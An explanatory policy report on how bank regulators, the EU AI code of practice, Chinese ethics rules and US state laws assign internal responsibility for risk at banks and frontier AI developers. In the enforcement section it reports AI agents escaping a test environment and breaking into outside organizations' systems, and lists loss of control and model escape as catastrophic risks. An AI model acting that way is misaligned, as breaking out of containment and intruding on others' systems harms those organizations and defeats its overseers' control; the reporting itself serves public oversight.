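In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. The OCC (2025) estimated that this would reduce the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, and asked whether it should rescind the standards altogether. Under the proposal, it could still apply the standards to a smaller bank with highly complex operations, but expected to do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

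The OCC argued that the standards were too prescriptive for most banks. They specify what each line must do, when the risk department should report a problem and what an internal audit report should contain. The OCC estimated that the paperwork takes a covered bank 3,776 hours. It argued that without the standards, a bank could design an arrangement that suited its business, and directors would have more time for strategy and major risks. Banks below the threshold would still have to manage risk soundly.

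Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*, a law firm's article supporting the proposal, also objected that the OCC could interpret the standards in almost any way it chose. It noted that the Federal Reserve's own rules might still apply to banks with at least $100 billion in assets.

Under the proposal, Regulation YY would still require a banking group with $300 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer. But the OCC would no longer expect the board to approve her dismissal or to hear about her serious disagreements with the chief executive, which are two of the provisions that help a risk officer stand up to management.

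The OCC does not appear to have finalized the change. The guidelines were still in the federal regulations on August 24, 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *OCC Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards for Certain Large Insured National Banks*.

People have cited Silicon Valley Bank's failure to argue for both stricter and narrower supervision. Jeremy Newell, a banking lawyer, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners had come to act too much like management consultants. He thought that tougher supervision or more rules would not be enough, and that examiners should pay more attention to the core financial risks that had brought down the bank. The OCC quoted his testimony in its proposal. Examiners could have seen the danger in the bank's bonds and uninsured deposits without reading a committee's charter. But poor management had let those risks build up, and examiners who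 wait for a financial loss may have little time left to act.

Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, made a similar argument against the Fed's November 2025 change to its ratings for large holding companies. The ratings cover capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, and a company can now count as "well managed" even if one of the three is deficient. Silicon Valley Bank would have met the new test with the ratings it received in August 2022, when examiners had already found its governance deficient.

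On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted a rule that limits when their examiners can formally criticize a bank. The rule, which applies from November 2, 2026, covers the "matter requiring attention", a formal warning that obliges a bank to correct a problem and report to its board. An examiner may issue one only if the bank has broken a banking law or has departed from prudent practice in a way that has materially harmed its finances or could reasonably be expected to. Sanneh (2026), in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*, reported that the rule leaves more of the responsibility for managing risk with the banks.

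The agencies define harm by its effect on capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or exposure to market changes. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026) notes that this list covers every part of a bank's standard supervisory rating except management. The article supports the rule as a limit on subjective criticism. An examiner can still raise a lesser weakness informally, but the bank does not have to tell its directors or produce a plan to fix it.

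Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices”* (2026) adds that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance. If Federal Reserve examiners apply the same test, they will find it easier to criticize a bank for having no risk officer than for having one without power. Leaving the post empty may violate Regulation YY, so an examiner could issue a warning without predicting any loss. If executives ignore the officer, the examiner must first show how this could materially harm the bank's finances.

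## AI rules that name internal functions in Europe and China, 2023 to 2026

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union (EU) code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes in detail who inside an AI developer should handle severe risks, but a developer can lawfully choose another arrangement. The European Commission published the code on July 10, 2025. Since December 2023, China has required organizations that do ethically sensitive AI research to have an ethics committee, which can refuse to approve a project.

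Independent experts drafted the European chapter over nine months, taking comments from AI companies and civil society groups. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments. Commitment 8 covers responsibility for "systemic risks", large-scale dangers posed by the most capable models. Every company that signs the chapter must examine at least these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

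### Four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 follows the three lines model closely. It places oversight with a specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or with an independent body, such as a council. It does not bar the chief executive from the committee. The chapter defines independence for outside evaluators, but not for such a council.

The owners, such as the head of research or the head of product, must manage how the firm assesses and reduces the risk and responds to any serious incident. They also make the managers below them responsible for particular research areas or products.

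The executive who monitors this work is also responsible for conducting risk assessments, and must not run research or product development. She might be a chief risk officer or a "Vice President, Safety & Security Framework". US bank rules require a similar separation and also specify whom a chief risk officer reports to. Measure 8.1 does not specify whom the monitoring executive reports to, who appoints her, who sets her pay or who can dismiss her.

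Someone such as a head of internal audit is responsible for assurance, which means telling the board or independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate. An internal audit function or an equivalent and, where appropriate, outside auditors support this person. Smaller companies don't need such a function if their directors periodically assess the arrangements.

### Why the head of product owns the risk

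There are good reasons to make the head of product, rather than the safety staff, the owner of a product's risks. He controls the schedule and the engineers, so he can reduce a risk directly. A safety team that owned the risk would have to answer for decisions it could not make. Giving him ownership may also prevent the complacency that Pernell and colleagues suspected among bank traders. But, like a bank's head of lending, he has the most to gain from going ahead.

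The design closely resembles proposals by Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI. His 2022 paper on the three lines model also gave ownership to research and product executives. It described a "cascading responsibility structure" beneath them, and Measure 8.1 uses the same phrase.

Schuett (2023) then argued for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Internal auditors who report directly to the board could find risk practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. Schuett distinguishes this job from in-house model testing. Internal auditors examine how the company handles risk, which could include whether anyone acted on the results of tests of a model's ability to write malicious software.

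He also names three weaknesses. Audits slow the work down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the auditors may not recognize a bad practice. The last problem could be serious at an AI developer, because few people know both auditing and how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

The paper gives "Chief Audit Executive" and "Head of Internal Audit" as the usual titles for the top auditor, and Measure 8.1 uses the same two examples. Markus Anderljung, one of the chapter's vice-chairs, came from the same research center as Schuett. These links suggest that the paper may have influenced Commitment 8, but the commitment cites no academic source, and its drafters could have taken the same ideas from the IIA or from bank regulation.

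*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses what auditors should examine besides individual models, how much technical information they need, whether to hire them from outside, and how often they should audit. It argues that internal audit would help companies meet the code, but leaves to future research how internal auditors, outside evaluators, safety teams and boards should divide the work.

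### How much a company has to copy

A company that signs the code allocates the four responsibilities "as suitable" for its structure, and it has to include internal and external assurance providers only "if available". The more specific arrangement, with a board committee and a separate monitoring executive, is one way to comply. A company that adopts all of it, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1.

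A developer that makes its head of research the monitoring executive as well loses the presumption, but it has not necessarily broken the code. It can still argue that the combination suits its structure, which would be easier for a laboratory with 40 employees than for one with 4,000.

Even following the whole code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has complied with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, so Commitment 8's requirement for named internal functions applies only to companies that sign, and they can adapt it.

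METR, an organization that tests AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical developer, and companies can use it as a template. It draws mainly on the European chapter, and its part on risk responsibility covers the same three topics as Commitment 8: responsibilities, resources and risk culture.

### Computing power and freedom to object

Under Measure 8.2, a company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with responsibility for systemic risk. A risk analyst at a bank can question a rent forecast with a spreadsheet, but safety staff at an AI developer may have to run a model thousands of times, on chips that the research department wants for training the next model. If the research department has reserved every chip until the launch date, safety staff cannot finish their tests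 before launch, whatever their formal authority.

The measure requires resources to be "appropriate" for the risk and sets no minimum. However, each company must send a report on its model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must describe the access and resources the company gave its internal testing teams, so the Office has a chance to notice a shortage.

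Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven example signs of one. In such a culture, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions about risk. Those who assess risks have enough independence and suitable incentives to reach an unbiased view. Staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. They use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports. The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who reports a systemic risk to the authorities on reasonable grounds.

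That last example would matter most to a safety researcher who has lost an argument with the head of product. It covers dismissal, demotion, negative evaluations and a hostile workplace. But it is only an example of an indicator, which is weaker than a promise. The EU's separate law on whistleblowers still applies, but the experts who led the drafting thought the legal protection had gaps. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they asked the AI Office to create its own channel for anonymous reports.

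Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the EU AI Office's secure inbox, through which engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report a provider and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Employees can use it if a manager ignores them, but the Office would probably need time to investigate, and the model might be on sale by then.

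### Who decides on release

Commitment 4 allows a company to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable", but does not specify who decides this. The monitoring executive conducts risk assessments, the owner manages the assessment process, and the board committee oversees both. A company's own rules could give any of the three the final decision.

The opening dispute was over an AI model's ability to break into computer networks. Suppose the model's developer has signed the code. Its safety framework must then define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do. One level might be the ability to break into a typical company's network without human help. The model succeeded in 12 of 40 test attempts, which the safety staff regard as reaching that level.

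The chapter supports each side in part. It calls for companies to document how a test differs from real conditions, which supports the head of product's complaint that the target was too easy. He can also point out that customers will face filters, because the company may take its safeguards into account. But the company must leave a safety margin in case the test missed some of the model's abilities or users get around the filters. The size of that margin is again a matter of judgment, and the chapter does not specify whose judgment prevails.

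If the company concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it must act, for example by withholding or restricting the model, and it must add safeguards and assess the risk again. The chapter does not limit how many times the company can repeat this process. Testing again after adding a filter is more defensible than Barr Laboratories' retesting of failed drug batches, because the product has changed. But the head of product could keep adjusting the filter until the model passes one particular test. As a partial defense, the company's report to the AI Office must include all test results relevant to understanding the risk, along with random samples of what the model did.

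The report must also justify the release and describe how the company decided on it, including any role outside evaluators played. A full description could reveal that the head of product overruled the monitoring executive. The company sends the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but the office may allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days to send the complete version. The office does not have to approve the release first.

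### OpenAI and Anthropic before the code

OpenAI and Anthropic had both published safety frameworks before the final chapter appeared, and they gave their safety staff different powers. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision and accepted any remaining risk, and a board committee oversaw the process. In the code's terms, the leadership owned the risk, the advisory group handled support and monitoring, and the committee provided oversight.

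Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 gave more power to a single official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving decisions to train or deploy a model. The officer and the chief executive made the main judgments about whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The company planned to have outsiders review about once a year whether it had followed the policy's procedures.

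An officer who must approve a release has more power than the code's monitoring executive, whose approval need not be required. But by October 2024 Anthropic had given the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer. If the science job made him responsible for the research that creates the risk, he would not qualify as the monitoring executive under the presumption in Measure 8.1, and would fit the role of owner better. OpenAI separated advisers from decision-makers more clearly, but the advisers could be overruled.

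Both documents predate the chapter, so they cannot show whether signing it changed anything. Outsiders may not be able to tell from later versions either, because a company must give the AI Office its full framework but need only publish a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Article 55 and the companies that signed

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act itself does not require a risk committee or an executive to monitor risk. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties, mentions governance processes as one way to manage the risks. A company that ignores its safety chief therefore breaks the Act only if it also fails to meet one of its Article 55 duties.

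The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The chapter's drafters assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories of the full code in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Many of the 28 are small firms whose models are probably not advanced enough for the Safety and Security chapter to matter to them.

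### What the Commission has asked so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can request technical documents, test models, demand corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

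The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to August 24 and says that providers of the most capable models received extra questions about Article 55. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to August 29 and lists the safety topics as model safety and security, outside testing, and monitoring after release. The published accounts mention no question about who inside a company is responsible for risk.

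By then two companies had disclosed serious incidents. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations' systems during security tests. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents as the first test of the new powers.

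The Commission sent both companies further questions in the autumn. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The last question comes closest to Commitment 8, because a company could answer it by describing a new committee or officer.

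Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Dividing responsibility clearly does not help much if neither the owner of a risk nor the executive who monitors it knows that an incident has happened.

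In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies it had received on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. It had not fined Anthropic or OpenAI.

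Any case would face a legal difficulty, because the AI Act exempts some research and the incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission adopts that view, it will have to examine how the companies supervised their tests, and perhaps who was supposed to stop them.

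The EU would depend heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three civil society groups and their supporters told EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. It would be harder to verify whether an executive responsible for monitoring had any real influence.

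### Ethics committees in China

China's Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial) took effect on December 1, 2023. They require universities, research institutes and companies working in fields such as AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including experts in the relevant science, in ethics and in law, and some members from outside the organization.

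The committee can approve a project, ask for changes or refuse it. A decision needs the agreement of two-thirds of the members present. The committee also monitors approved projects and can suspend or end them. These powers are much closer to a drug maker's veto than anything in Commitment 8. But the company sets up the committee that is supposed to restrain it, and because the committee reviews research, a dispute about whether to release a finished model may never reach the committee.

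Some AI work needs a further review by outside experts. This includes developing models that can mobilize public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks. The committees submit annual reports to a government platform, which gives the authorities some view of the committees' work but does not show the public how often committees refuse a company's project.

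Separate Chinese rules have covered recommendation algorithms since March 2022 and synthetic media since January 2023. They require companies to have procedures for algorithm review and ethics review. A company that registers an algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, must also identify a person responsible for algorithm security, which gives the regulator someone to contact when something goes wrong. But the rules do not give that person the power to stop a product, so someone who advised against releasing an algorithm may still have to answer for it after superiors release it.

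## American laws on AI governance, disclosure and audit, 2025 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but each company decides who inside it is responsible. These laws mainly require disclosure, though a company must also follow the arrangement it publishes. The European code, by contrast, suggests an owner, a monitoring executive and a board committee.

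The three laws cover much the same companies. A "large frontier developer" is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in a specified way, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

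### California asks for a description

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including setting danger thresholds, protecting unreleased models from theft and responding to incidents.

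Two of the ten items concern decisions inside the company. One is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The other is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively itself. SB 53 does not specify who does the review or who makes the decision. A company could satisfy the law by describing either a board committee that can stop any release or a head of product who consults the safety staff and then decides.

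When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It does not have to report who approved the release or whether anyone objected. A company that signs the European code must tell the AI Office how it decided to release the model.

The legislature's stated aim for SB 53 was "to create more transparency". It noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. The law made publishing these frameworks compulsory, but companies could still divide responsibility among their staff as they chose.

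### What holds a company to its own framework

Suppose the developer in the opening dispute has published a framework under which its chief safety officer must approve the release of any model that can break into a typical company's network. The safety staff find that the new model can do this, and the officer refuses to approve its release. The head of product releases the model anyway, with the chief executive's support.

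If a company breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can sue under SB 53 for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the company then announces that it followed the framework, it may commit a second violation, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The company can defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

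But SB 53 does not make the model illegal to sell, whereas a US drug maker cannot lawfully sell a batch that its quality unit has rejected. The penalty is also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, about the smallest that the law covers, takes in roughly $58 million in six weeks, the time another round of testing would take. If the delay cost it even 2 percent of that, it would lose more than the maximum penalty for one violation. The company may worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit under another law.

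The company can also change the framework, and it has 30 days to publish and explain a material change. It could apparently drop the requirement for the officer's approval, release the model the next day and tell the public weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the published version still applied. Either way, the company would have to justify the change publicly, which a bank's executives don't have to do when they waive their own credit policy.

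SB 53 therefore gives some legal force to whatever arrangement a company has chosen, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep that arrangement vague. The attorney general can penalize a company for overriding its safety officer only if the company promised the officer a veto. If the framework merely commits executives to considering the officer's advice, they can consider it briefly and still release the model.

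### New York drops the senior officer

New York came closer to requiring a named function. The first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required large developers to write a safety and security protocol that designated senior compliance personnel, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025, after agreeing on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

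The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely follows SB 53, and dropped the duty to designate senior personnel. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects as in California, including "internal governance practices". The only staff the developer must name are three contacts for the state, the first of whom is "responsible for receiving inquiries", a job a junior lawyer could do. The amended Act is therefore less specific about who is responsible inside the company than the original, which Hochul had criticized for lacking specificity.

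New York can impose larger penalties than California for repeated violations. A company can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including for failing to follow its own framework. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act. The office can write rules to carry out the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could perhaps ask developers to explain who can stop a release. Requiring a company to give somebody that power would be harder to justify as a reporting requirement.

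By late November 2026 the state had opened a portal for developers to register, and its attorney general had announced a unit to enforce AI laws. A guide in the National Law Review advised developers to assign an owner to each commitment in their framework and to keep evidence of how risk assessments influenced decisions. The Act does not require such owners, but a company that has them can more easily show a regulator that it takes the framework seriously. Edelman described employers responding to vague discrimination law in much the same way, by opening offices that a judge could see. But the owner of a commitment might only handle its paperwork and have no say over the launch date.

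### How a safety researcher can reach the directors

SB 53 also requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously, without going through their managers. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report.

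SB 53 requires companies to share employees' safety reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, and one of those officers may be the head of product. Sarbanes-Oxley required a similar process for complaints about accounting, but those go to a committee of independent directors. If a safety researcher wants a release delayed by six weeks, the directors could first hear of the objection when customers are already using the model.

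The researcher may also find it hard to show that her complaint qualifies. She must believe in good faith that the company's activities present "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The test result in the opening dispute is ambiguous, so she might hesitate to call the danger specific and substantial. Her complaint is much easier to make if the company's framework required the safety officer's approval and the company released the model without it, because she can report that breach without settling the argument about the test. A published framework that assigns responsibility precisely can therefore help safety staff even if the attorney general never sues.

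She can also go to the attorney general or a federal authority, but only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. If the company dismisses her, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

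Illinois requires the same kind of anonymous process, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries. California's SB 53 already requires both, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as going further than California. The law firm also notes that New York's Act has no whistleblower provisions.

Connecticut has a narrower law. It focuses on internal mechanisms for reporting risks and on protecting whistleblowers, according to the news site PYMNTS's summary of a post by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Such a law helps worried employees be heard, which is useful when executives don't know about a problem. It is less useful in the opening dispute, where the executives know about the problem and disagree.

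### Illinois sends in an auditor

Illinois went further than the other states when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act, including the duty to publish and follow a framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

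An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill, was more explicit about what that assessment should include. It required the auditor to examine the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out its duties. That comes closer than anything in SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act to requiring a check on whether a safety officer has real authority. The auditor would only report on how much authority the company had given the officer, however, and the provision would not grant her any.

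An audit could still reveal an override. Suppose a developer's framework requires its safety officer to approve every release, but the auditor finds only three approvals for the year's four releases. The audit report must describe and explain the deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The attorney general can then seek penalties as large as New York's. In California, the attorney general might never learn of the missing approval unless an employee reported it.

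If the framework only requires the company to consult its safety officer, the auditor will look for evidence of consultation and will probably find it in an email. An auditor who thinks the officer has too little power could say so in the assessment of internal controls. But the Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and accountants developed those standards to check financial accounts. The standards include no measure of how much authority a safety officer needs, so two honest auditors could disagree about the same company.

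The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The engrossed Illinois bill barred either from having a financial interest in the other and barred the company from making payment depend on the results. It did not specify who inside the company should choose the auditor, so the executive whose decisions the auditor will examine could run the selection. Sarbanes-Oxley took that power from executives and gave it to independent directors. The company could also require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and restrict note-taking, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder to check a large file thoroughly.

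### California regulates auditors before requiring audits

A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols, but the final law left this requirement out. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, the audits would not have started until 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow.

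In September 2026 the state began to regulate the auditors instead. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, which Mondaq describes as a compulsory tier and a voluntary one. AB 1405, the compulsory tier, requires anyone who audits an AI company's internal controls for compliance with state law to register with California's Government Operations Agency from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or audit a company if they have an interest likely to impair their objectivity. They also may not staff the audit with anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must report whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

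SB 813 creates the voluntary tier, in which the agency designates some auditors as "independent verification organizations" after they show expertise in assessing AI risks. On September 18, California Governor Newsom set earlier deadlines for both tiers in *Executive Order N-9-26*, which requires the agency to publish the criteria for verifiers by May 1, 2027, and to set up the registry by December 1, 2027.

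Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires an AI developer to hire an auditor, although Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that industry could not be expected "to simply grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The main incentive to get an audit is that if somebody sues a developer over harm its model caused, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This may make an audit worth paying for if the developer expects a good result, but a developer that has been overriding its safety officer has a reason to avoid one.

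The independence rules also can't remove an auditor's wish to keep a client. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers so that the developers would want to keep working with them, according to the nonprofit news organization CalMatters. This is one person's account, but Saurous had little to gain from suggesting that organizations like METR might be too lenient. AI auditors may well face more pressure than financial auditors, who can choose among thousands of listed companies. Few companies train the most advanced models, so an AI auditor who upsets one of them could lose a large part of the market.

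### A voluntary accord and stalled federal bills

The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. At a meeting on September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts the executives' support for self-regulation at that meeting with California's new laws.

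The accord calls for a board committee, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require, and a company that signed the accord but never created the committee would not break the law by that failure alone. But if the company describes the committee in the framework it publishes in California, SB 53 requires it to comply with that description, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. A company that wants to avoid this can leave the committee out of its framework or describe its powers loosely.

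Members of Congress from both parties have proposed mandatory rules. According to the summary of Tam's post, these include independent audits, incident reporting, evaluations before release and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. The summary lists no proposal for a designated safety officer or board committee. None of the bills had become law by late November.

### Two reports on what California should do next

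Two reports published in November 2026 recommend different next steps. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the approach behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes so quickly that legislating too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, the report recommends that the law let them design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and that government bodies then check their claims.

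This argument is fairly strong for roles inside a company. There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk, and the study of banks that Dodd-Frank required to create risk committees found little clear benefit. A legislature that had required every AI developer to appoint a chief risk officer in 2025 would have been guessing that the role would help. If companies try different arrangements, regulators may learn which ones work.

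But regulators can learn this only if companies disclose enough to compare. Under SB 53, a company can describe its governance in general terms and never report a decision that overruled safety staff. Singer and colleagues think more should follow SB 53, and they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Some contributors have since joined organizations with a stake in the rules. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, now works for Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, now works for OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Developers would benefit from rules that let them design their own practices, though these moves don't show that the argument is wrong.

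California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report advised by four outside experts, on November 18, the same week that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the report's main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

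Neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters' longer list of recommendations includes a named safety officer or committee inside the company. The proposals could still strengthen the safety staff in the opening dispute, who now have to persuade colleagues that the model has reached a threshold the company wrote for itself. A state standard would give them something closer to a drug maker's specification, and the head of product would have to satisfy an outside tester as well as his own staff. How much this helped would depend on how precise the standard was.

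To address the pressure that Saurous described, the report also recommends that California license verifiers and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise. It suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers, so that developers no longer choose their own. A verifier could then criticize a developer without risking next year's contract. The developer would still control much of the information the verifier needs, and an assigned verifier might know less about the company than one that had worked with it for years.

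CalMatters reported that the panel also wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees and shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. State legislators can introduce new bills when they return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them quickly on incident reporting and the power to order a shutdown.

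## OpenAI's safety committee under agreements with two states, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a board committee that can stop the company from releasing an AI model. No statute required OpenAI to create the committee. Its powers rest partly on promises OpenAI made to California and Delaware in October 2025, when it wanted both states to accept a new corporate structure.

OpenAI is a non-profit that controls a for-profit business. In 2025 it planned to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which can earn profits for shareholders but has a stated public purpose. State attorneys general supervise charities, so Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware could object. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first proposed ending the non-profit's oversight of the business,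 but changed the plan after pressure from both attorneys general. Jennings was acting for the non-profit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity".

### A committee of the non-profit

OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. That September the non-profit's board gave the committee the powers that the two states later asked OpenAI to preserve. By November 2025 it had four members and a new chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter (Fortune, 2025).

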